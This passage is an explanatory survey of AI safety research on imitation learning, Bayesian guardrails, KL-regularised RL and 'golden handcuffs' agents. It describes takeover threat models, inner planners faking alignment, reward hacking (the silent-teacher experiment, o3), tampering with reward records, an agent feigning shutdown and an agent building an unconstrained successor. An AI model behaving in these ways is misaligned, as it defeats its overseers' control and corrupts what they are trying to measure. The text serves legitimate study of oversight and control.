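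Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. The set of models has to include the demonstrator's true policy, which is unrealistic for a human demonstrator, and the designers have to estimate w to choose α.

### Would an imitator take over?

Cohen and Hutter make a simpler argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which covers advanced imitators of any design. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects a catastrophe needs a careful argument for every step, and they reply to six attempts to give one.

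Three of these attempts suggest that an imitator could learn the wrong explanation of its data. David Krueger, an AI researcher, observed that "do X optimally" is often simpler than "do X as a person would". An imitator might learn the first and then take over the world to ensure X. Cohen and Hutter answer that the data rule this out, because no person has ever pursued a goal that way. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from an optimal planner. Assuming that people are optimal only in a few special situations would make the explanation of the whole dataset more complicated.

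The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator of human text that comes to believe it is in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter grant that somebody could start such a story on purpose. But the imitator would then write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. A character's plan can succeed in the story even if it wouldn't work in the real world.

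Christiano's argument resembles the problem that won the largest prize in the contest over Cohen's boxed agent. The imitator might model its data as the output of beings in a simulated universe, who could later mislead it for their own purposes. To match the data, these beings would have to pick our world from a range of worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis could pick from this range directly, and would be simpler because it leaves out the beings.

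This reply depends on judging which program is shorter, and Christiano claimed only that the argument might be correct. The 2022 imitator has a further protection as long as the true model is among those kept, because a malicious model can then only lower the probability of an action, which makes the imitator ask for help more often.

### Planners inside a predictor

The other three arguments concern a part of the imitator that pursues its own goals. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part that makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately, and might seize the world's resources to do so. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation. To plan a takeover, it would need a more complicated model in which its choices also affect the rest of the world, and it has no evidence for such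 a model.

This is compatible with the 2022 argument about reward, in which an agent tests the camera model even if it assigns that model a low probability. That agent already acts in the outside world and has many steps left in which to benefit from a test. The part that Yudkowsky describes has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation, and its goal extends only to the next prediction.

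In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person's reasoning about how to achieve a goal must itself be capable of that reasoning. Cohen and Hutter agree, but say that the ability it needs is the human kind, which is usually good and a bit lazy. They also distinguish producing a plan from carrying it out. A subroutine might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but the emails have no effect unless something sends them.

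The sixth argument, which applies a concern from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is that an imitator could contain a planner that imitates people in training only to keep its own goals. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would believe its world continues after the next training update, since it could predict just as well without that belief. They also argue that training would remove the planner. Some other part of the network must do the imitating, and the planner only approves the result. A part that always answered "yes" would work equally well, so training would not favor keeping the planner's more complicated abilities.

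Cohen and Hutter are less confident of this last point because it depends on the network's design. GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training is a reason for some caution about their first reply, but that model had been trained with reinforcement learning, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about pure imitators.

### What copying people leaves out

Critics have objected that no human has ever ruled the world, so an imitator has no examples of what people do with such power, and some people would surely use it to subjugate everyone else. This is a good objection to confident predictions about what an imitator would do once it had control. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an imitator wouldn't gain control in the first place, because doing so would require abilities that no human has shown.

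Imitators might nevertheless acquire such abilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and 11 co-authors point out that developers train a language model on the writing of almost everyone, so it can combine more knowledge than any individual. It can also use fast search tools and run as many copies that quickly share information. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much in a year as one person could in ten million years. Each copy could faithfully imitate a person for any given hour, but no data show what so many copies would do together.

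They also warn that imitation can reproduce human faults. A model trained on many kinds of people can act like a deceptive person or one determined to survive, and its developers can't anticipate every prompt that might bring this out. Cohen co-wrote this warning the same year the imitation paper appeared in *AI Magazine*. The two positions are compatible, since a system can be dangerous without being likely to cause extinction. But if a system can reproduce human faults, human-like behaviour may not be safe enough at a much larger scale.

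Another limit is that companies seldom stop at imitation. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, all the leading language models are RL agents penalized for departing from a predictive model. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover the RL part. It also doesn't cover an imitator whose developers use RL to keep it learning on the job, as a person does over months of work.

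### Explaining people instead of imitating them

In their 2025 paper, Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors propose an alternative called Scientist AI. One component would generate theories that explain its data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. If someone writes that AI will never surpass humans, an imitator learns to write similar sentences, while Scientist AI would treat the sentence as evidence about its author and separately estimate whether it is true.

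The paper divides agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. It proposes an intelligent system that has no goals and can affect the world only by answering questions. Because even an answer can change events, as when a forecast influences an election, the system could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. These are research plans, presented without equations. The proposed uses are helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

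The mathematics for checking agents came slightly earlier, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies a guardrail, a program that blocks any action with too high a probability of causing harm. The guardrail chooses which theories of the world to keep by the same rule that the 2022 imitator uses to choose models of the demonstrator. It then uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory it keeps, whereas the imitator uses the lowest probability that its models give each action.

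For example, an agent proposes an action, and the guardrail has three theories about what would follow:

| | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.70 | 1% |
| Second theory | 0.25 | 2% |
| Third theory | 0.05 | 60% |

The weighted average is 4.2%, so a guardrail that applied a 5% limit to the average would allow the action. With α = 0.01, the cautious guardrail keeps all three theories, uses the 60% estimate and blocks the action. With α = 0.1, it drops the third theory and allows the action.

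Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm. For 95% confidence and a prior weight of 0.01, α must be below 0.0005. Their result for independent observations from a fixed process is simpler. After enough data, using only the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm is sufficient, but they don't calculate how much data that takes.

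The guardrail can also block attempts to falsify records of harm. One theory may treat harm as the event itself, and another as the record of it. Like the box and camera models, they make the same predictions until the records fail. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until then, so it can block the first attempt if the first theory counts falsifying the records as harm.

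In a simulation, an agent chose among ten levers on a machine that exploded whenever a reward was too high. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as using the average, so the extra caution didn't clearly help in this test. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities did badly when it allowed up to a 10% risk of explosion per action, because 25 actions at that level of risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

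The theorem assumes that the true theory has some prior weight and that the guardrail can compute the weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems, along with the risk of an agent learning to exploit errors in an approximate guardrail.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio announced a non-profit that would put safety ahead of commercial aims. LawZero's most detailed safety argument so far is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Cohen is again a co-author, as is David Hyland of Oxford.

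The predictor's training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Most text enters as a claim with its source and date, while measurements, proofs and the results of computations can enter as facts. To explain why somebody claimed X, the predictor has to account for whether X is true. This is meant to stop it from simply learning what people tend to say. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished method for it.

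Their main requirement, consequence-invariance, is that training never favours a predictor because of the consequences of its answers. Developers can add observed consequences to the data for a later training run, but only as further facts to explain. In a causal diagram, no path would lead from the predictor's released answers to its current training objective.

An example in the paper shows that an accurate predictor can still steer what it predicts. A number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the probability of an increase, and any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. It could therefore steer the number towards 5 while remaining accurate. Consequence-invariance rules this out by requiring the predictor's forecasts to treat positive and negative numbers as mirror images. The protection is incomplete, because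 steering towards zero also meets this requirement.

The safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even behind a guardrail:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors with about the same training error are dangerous. R is the largest such fraction at any level of error, and C is the most that training could multiply it by. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is simple algebra once they have assumed that C exists, and that nobody can compute either number in practice.

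They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For instance, a mental-health chatbot might cause serious harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But neural networks often make many errors for a single reason. If one misconception about vulnerable people caused all 10,000 approvals, the relevant probability would be that of the misconception, which might not be small.

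Researchers could look for dangerous predictors at a given level of error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. Its measure of harm depends on the best inferences from the available data, so even a perfect predictor could miss a danger that the data don't reveal.

### Usefulness and competition from agents

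LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as showing "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That is plausible for hidden goals, if the assumptions hold. But safety may still reduce usefulness, since a guardrail can withhold good answers and many customers want a system that does the work for them. People who use the safer system could then fall behind those with less cautious AI, as Christiano expected of the boxed agent's users.

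In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors wrote that companies compete for profit and countries for military advantage, and that both kinds of competition favour more autonomous systems. They saw global coordination as the only solution, and hoped that countries would agree more easily if they could get many of the same benefits without agents. They also argued that a predictor can help to design experiments, and that companies that build agents anyway could use one to check those agents.

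A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and calls for technical and legal safeguards. LawZero is researching agents built on its predictor, and the 2026 theorem does not cover such agents. The ban that Cohen and Bengio proposed in *Science* would forbid such a system if it became a sufficiently capable long-term planner.

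## Keeping a reward maximiser close to a trusted policy (2024–2026)

Imitators and predictors lack the main attraction of reinforcement learning (RL), the ability to do better than their examples. A common compromise is to start with an imitator, improve it with RL, and penalise it for straying too far from its original behaviour. Language model developers have used this method for years. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that it would not reliably restrain an advanced agent, and Cohen and colleagues presented the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. In April 2026 Aram Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a different restraint, which is to design an agent that always believes it has a lot to lose.

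Both papers came after Cohen's move to Berkeley, but they draw heavily on the Oxford work. The 2024 paper takes its definition of an unprecedented event from the pessimistic agent of 2020, its remedy from the 2022 imitator that asks for help, and its reason for considering near-maximal reward dangerous from the 2022 argument about tampering. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is a simpler successor to the pessimistic agent.

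### The price of unusual behaviour

The usual restraint is KL regularisation. It compares the agent's policy with a fixed reference policy, typically the language model as it was before RL. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(agent || reference)

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the reference's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. Logarithms to base 2 give the divergence in bits. An agent that always takes an action to which the reference gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a divergence of about 10 bits, and for a one-in-a-million action it is about 20. Each unit of divergence lowers the agent's objective by λ, a positive number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for this penalty, which is that an agent that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward.

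With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The best policy then multiplies the reference's probability for each action by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the warehouse robot's reference policy sorts parcels 99.9% of the time, for a reward of 0.5, and holds a picture of a full shelf in front of the camera 0.1% of the time, for a reward of 1:

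| λ | Best probability of holding up the picture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

If the reference gave the picture a probability of zero, the robot would never hold it up, whatever the value of λ. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every possible next token (a word or part of a word) some probability. The probability of a long passage can be extremely small without being zero.

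### The penalty in recent training methods

The claim by Cohen and his co-authors that all leading language models are trained with such a penalty is too sweeping for the methods of 2025 and 2026. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight Chinese model, keeps the penalty as an adjustable term but finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a smaller model for science problems, says the penalty was dropped because the policy and the reference would not both fit in the memory of the developers' two processors.

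There is also an argument for dropping the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that it was adopted for rewards that come from a learned model of human judgement, which is trained on answers from the reference policy. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, there is no learned reward model to protect, and the penalty may only slow learning. This argument is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but less reassuring for the tasks on which OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward, because programs scored those too.

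Other researchers still want the penalty, mostly for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as widely used to stop a model from losing abilities it had before RL, and proposes applying it only to correct answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work for and against the penalty and adds that the optimal policy is degenerate without one.

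Some methods also use a KL term to keep each update small. In experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard RL method collapsed without the term when rewards were sparse. The reference in those experiments was the recent version of the policy that had generated the training data. Because such a reference moves during training, many small updates can still take the policy far from anything its developers trusted.

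The 2024 criticism therefore applies directly to only some current systems. That is no reason to worry less about the rest, because the criticism is that the penalty is too weak, and a model trained without one is even less constrained.

### Close to the copy, far from the person

Before RL, a language model is an imperfect imitator of the people who wrote its training text. There are three policies: the trusted person's, the imitator's and the agent's. Training the imitator makes KL(person || imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent || imitator) small. The designers also want KL(agent || person) to be small.

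With ordinary distances, this would follow. If Oxford is close to Reading and Reading is close to Slough, Oxford can't be very far from Slough. This rule is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence does not obey it. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the person never chooses heads, the imitator chooses heads 1% of the time because it isn't sure, and the agent copies the imitator:

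| | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|
| Person from imitator | 0.014 |
| Agent from imitator | 0 |
| Agent from person | Infinite |

The last number is infinite because the agent sometimes does something that the person never does. If heads means driving off the loading dock, a robot that satisfies its constraint will still sometimes drive off. A divergence of about 0.2 bits would let the agent raise the probability of heads from 1% to 10%.

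In this example, the imitator's uncertainty is a flaw that more data would reduce, whereas the main theorem concerns uncertainty that is justified for an ideal imitator.

### A hundred bits for a million steps

The theorem is about a Bayesian imitator that considers every model of the person that a program could express and favours short programs. Let E be a simple event that has never happened before, such as the agent reaching step 2³⁰. Once E happens, there is a policy that gets as close as one likes to the maximum expected reward, and its total divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

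K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. K(U) covers the agent's objective, and is very small if the objective is just to add up rewards. K(E) covers a detector for the event, and the constant d covers the code that joins the pieces. The remaining term covers a number that determines when the program stops searching for a better policy. This number is the target value v multiplied by the probability ξ that the mixture gave to the whole history so far. Its description could be very long, but adjusting v can shorten it. Keeping seven binary digits of precision lowers the value by at most about 1%, and recording the size of the number takes perhaps 40 bits more for a history with a probability of 2^(−1,000,000,000).

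The proof uses the same technique as the safety theorem of 2020. Each model of the person has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward as well as possible. No data from before E can change the ratio of their weights. If the extra code takes 100 bits, the twins together hold at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the imitator's total weight. After E, the imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The divergence can't exceed 100 bits, however long the policy runs.

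In the 2020 work, the twin kept a pessimistic agent away from E. Here, the twin is a model of a person who changes completely after E, and a reward-seeking agent can use this model to excuse its own behaviour.

Over a million steps, 100 bits is an average of 0.0001 bits per step, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice. A penalty may not deter the agent either. If honest work earns 0.6 per step and tampering earns 1, tampering earns an extra 400,000 in total, so λ would have to exceed 4,000 units of reward per bit to deter it. An agent with a fixed lifetime budget can also imitate the person faithfully, which uses none of the budget, until a suitable event occurs, and then use all of it.

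The result holds even if the people who supplied the data would never seize control of their own reward. The data can't establish this for situations that neither they nor the imitator have seen, so a good Bayesian imitator remains uncertain about it.

### Why more data helps so slowly

More data would help little, because it uses up simple events very slowly and so leaves fairly simple ones for the agent to wait for. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event of a person's last month of life with the simplest one of their second month. The later event is presumably harder to describe, but not by much. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function is the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, which is only about 5 after a billion steps.

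The proof uses step counts as examples of simple unprecedented events. Reaching step 2³⁰ is unprecedented, and it takes barely more code to describe than reaching step 2²⁰. But the result covers events at any later time, and the simplest one may be far off. Just after step 2³⁰, the next power of two is another billion steps away, so the agent might be retired before reaching it. The practical concern depends more on how often simple unprecedented events occur in the world. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

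They also checked whether KL divergence was a bad choice, and found that total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. A limit on total variation distance caps how much the probability of any outcome can differ between two policies. With a cap of five percentage points, a reward maximiser would move five points of probability to the plan with the most reward, even if the reference policy was a perfect copy of a person who would never carry out that plan. Under a KL limit, by contrast, an action that is impossible for the reference stays impossible for the agent.

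The theorem does not by itself predict how real systems will behave. It shows that a high-reward policy exists close to the trusted one, but not that training will find it. The 2022 argument is the main source for the assumption that such a policy would be harmful. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that this imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. However, a real network might be more confident than the ideal imitator that people will go on behaving normally after step 2³⁰, in which case the same policy would diverge more from the network's predictions. Experiments can measure how readily a real model can be pushed into simple, unusual behaviour.

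### The silent teacher

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, which only predicts text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small program rated the student's sentiment and gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for happier students. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy, so the agent was supposed to make students happier while still sounding like a teacher Mixtral might write.

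Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual constant penalty per token, but it became negligible when the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed total divergence per episode, which is stricter than industry practice. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

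The 20-nat agents learned to send empty lines as the teacher. The student tended to reply with an empty line, which the sentiment program rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit in an episode. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, six fit in an episode and earn 5.4 in total, while if a silent one takes 8 tokens, 32 fit and earn 16. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges in.

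Most of the KL divergence from Mixtral came at the start. After a few empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence. The agents limited to 10 nats could not become completely silent, but they used nearly all of that limit to move towards silence.

*ARMOR* (2026), a study of KL penalties in later training, describes a weakness that helps to explain this. The penalty discourages a policy from producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but not from omitting the many good outputs that the reference would produce. For example, if a policy acting as a teacher stops teaching, it is penalised only for the first few silences.

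GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the policy named first:

| | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against 10-nat agent | 85% | 71% |
| Mixtral against 20-nat agent | 89% | 96% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82% | 86% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the episodes without changing the budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Even so, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents more often, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

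A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always follow a policy to which the reference gives a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, as in the coin example. Cohen and colleagues did not measure this, and nobody outside Mixtral's developers could easily check the training text.

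The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, while staying close to the trusted policy. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence was simple and earned high reward, but the high reward did not explain its simplicity. The experiment also had no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for, and the resulting teacher was rude rather than dangerous. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the RL training were too weak to test the theory directly.

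Experiments by other researchers point the same way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which one language model learned to write answers that another would rate highly, with either no KL penalty or one of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge's ratings showed that the resulting policies all hacked their reward in similar ways. A 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues had similarly found that the penalty brought no measurable improvement in true quality. These results suggest that the penalty is a poor defence against a flawed reward, even with models far short of the ideal, though they don't show that the twins in the proof are the cause.

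### Staying close to a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but using the 2022 imitator as the reference policy. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time.

The earlier example of a worker who fetches parcels or tidies shelves shows the difference. One model of the worker gives tidying a probability of 0.3 and an equally plausible one gives it 0.6. Suppose that the first is correct and that the agent decides to tidy all the time:

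| Reference | Probability of tidying | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| The worker | 0.30 | 1.74 |

The ordinary imitator makes the agent look closer to the worker than it is. The cautious imitator avoids this as long as it keeps the true model in its set. It then never gives an action a higher probability than the worker does, so any policy within a given budget of the cautious imitator is within the same budget of the worker. The twins also become harmless, because a model in which the worker behaves wildly after step 2³⁰ can't raise the probability of any action while a more ordinary model is still in the set.

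Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the second rule, the agent avoids anything the person might never do, rather than only what it knows they would never do.

The agent can still use its budget to make anything the worker does occasionally more likely. With 20 bits, it can turn a one-in-a-million lapse into a certainty. The remedy makes the reference only as trustworthy as the worker, so the designers still have to choose a budget too small to make the worker's worst lapses certain.

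If the plausible models disagree completely, the cautious imitator gives every action a probability of zero, so the agent must be able to decline to act and, ideally, call a person. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, either. One might train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same text may well miss the same possibilities.

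They also concede that a rule against inhuman behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people, and they expect no more than "decently-superhuman performance" from such an agent.

### Normal ends by abnormal means

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, readers disagreed about how restrictive this limit would be. One argued that if an agent can infer from past rewards what would be rewarded in a new situation, it can probably also infer what behaviour would be normal there, so staying close to how a person would act need not be more restrictive than RL already is.

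Another replied that people can reward things they would not do themselves. They might be happy to reward an AI for winning a chess game or curing malaria, even if it took steps they would never have taken. They thought AI had plenty of room to reach ordinary goals in unusual ways. This seems right, and it describes most of what companies hope to get from RL. It also makes the constraint hard to set, because a brilliant chess move and an attack on the scoring program may seem equally unlikely to come from a person.

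Another comment compared the result to adversarial examples in image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture, chosen to exploit a classifier's errors, makes the classifier mislabel it. The silent teacher likewise exploits a faulty reward while staying within a small distance of ordinary text. Measuring images at several scales helps against such attacks, so the commenter suggested requiring an agent's output to look normal both token by token and in summary. "The teacher said nothing for the whole lesson" would stand out in a summary even if each blank line looked normal after the one before. The commenter acknowledged that someone would have to test whether a model assigns lower probability to summaries of bad behaviour than to summaries of good behaviour.

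### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen change what the agent believes is possible, rather than requiring it to stay close to anyone's policy. The agent maximises expected reward nearly all the time. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its world-models also include rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After long experience of decent rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose, like an employee whose pay is too good to risk.

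Let L be 99, and suppose the warehouse robot has a familiar routine worth 0.8. A novel plan, perhaps holding up the picture, would be worth 1 if all went well, but the robot gives a probability of p to its leading to a reward of −99 forever. The plan is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

| Probability of permanent disaster | Value of the novel plan | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | Tries the plan |
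| 0.2% | 0.8 | Is indifferent |
| 1% | 0 | Keeps to its routine |

The robot rejects the plan if it considers permanent disaster more than 0.2% likely. If the worst reward it could imagine were 0, the plan would be worth 1 − p, where p is the probability it assigns to disaster, and the robot would try the plan unless p was more than 20%.

Sometimes the robot has no familiar routine to follow, for example because something unprecedented has just happened and every option looks risky. If the value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 99, this happens if the best plan has at least a 2% chance of permanent disaster and is worth at most 1 otherwise. The mentor can do anything from continuing the work to shutting the robot down.

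Since an agent this cautious would not explore on its own, mentors also take over at random. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in charge for a period that slowly lengthens as t grows. There can be several mentors, human or artificial.

### Improvements on the 2020 agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't need to search for the worst case or sample models. Its pessimism comes only from the wider range of rewards. The analysis also gives a rate of learning. For any fixed margin, the number of steps at which some mentor would have done better than the agent by that margin grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion.

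A rate is possible because the agent needs confidence only about the near future. Its confidence that the next hundred rewards won't be negative grows much faster than its confidence about all future rewards, and with discounting, the near ones matter most. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to show that the value of the best plan falls to −1 only a limited number of times, on average at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / prior weight of the true environment)

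With L = 99, γ = 0.9 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 69,000 steps over the agent's whole life.

The safety result is tidier too. Let E be an event that a program can recognise, and K(E) the length of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own policy never causes E until a mentor has. The proof again relies on world-models that turn disastrous when E happens. Unlike the 2020 guarantee, this one has no probability of failure and does not depend on how complex the true environment is.

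It also weakens gradually when there are precedents. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the agent still can't cause that event until it has already happened 36 times. For example, a robot would not be free to knock over a stack of pallets just because its mentor had done so once.

The constants are a serious problem. An L of 99 protects only against events for which K(E) + C is at most 6 bits, which is practically nothing. An event that takes 30 bits to describe requires an L of more than a billion, even if C is zero, and the limit on the agent's shortfall grows at least with the square of L. With a single mentor and the values of γ and the prior weight used above, the limit is uninformative for the first 2 × 10¹⁹ steps when L is 99, and for the first 10⁶¹ when L is a billion. A real agent might learn far sooner, but the proof gives no reason to expect an agent to be both well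 protected and quick to learn.

### Limits that the designers acknowledge

No computer can run this agent as defined. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate the ideal predictor well enough for developers to adapt existing training methods. They say that experiments are needed to find out whether any value of L is both safe and useful.

Like its predecessor, the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. It may be barred from achieving a result that requires better than human performance if no mentor can achieve it. The agent can still surpass its mentors at familiar kinds of work, but a cure for malaria would be unprecedented, so it might be barred. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, provided that someone can formally verify that they are safe, but this moves much of the original problem to the mentors.

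As with the robot's stack of pallets, each mentor must also act safely in any situation the agent and the other mentors leave it in. If the mentors are short programs, the theorem implies that the agent never takes an action that all of them would rule out. Human mentors are not short programs, so with them this holds only for actions that a simple test can identify.

The agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, much as some older designs had an agent plan as if its off switch did nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that if an agent of the older kind learned that its operators scrap machines that ignore the switch, it might pretend to shut down when they pressed it, then look for ways to make itself less vulnerable. They expect their own agent to be more robust because its own falling expectations trigger the handover to a mentor, so nobody has to notice the danger and press a switch.

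The agent might still build a successor without these constraints. If building it did not seem novel enough to bring in a mentor, the mentor might not step in until the successor was already running. The mentor would then take control of the original agent but might have no power over the successor.
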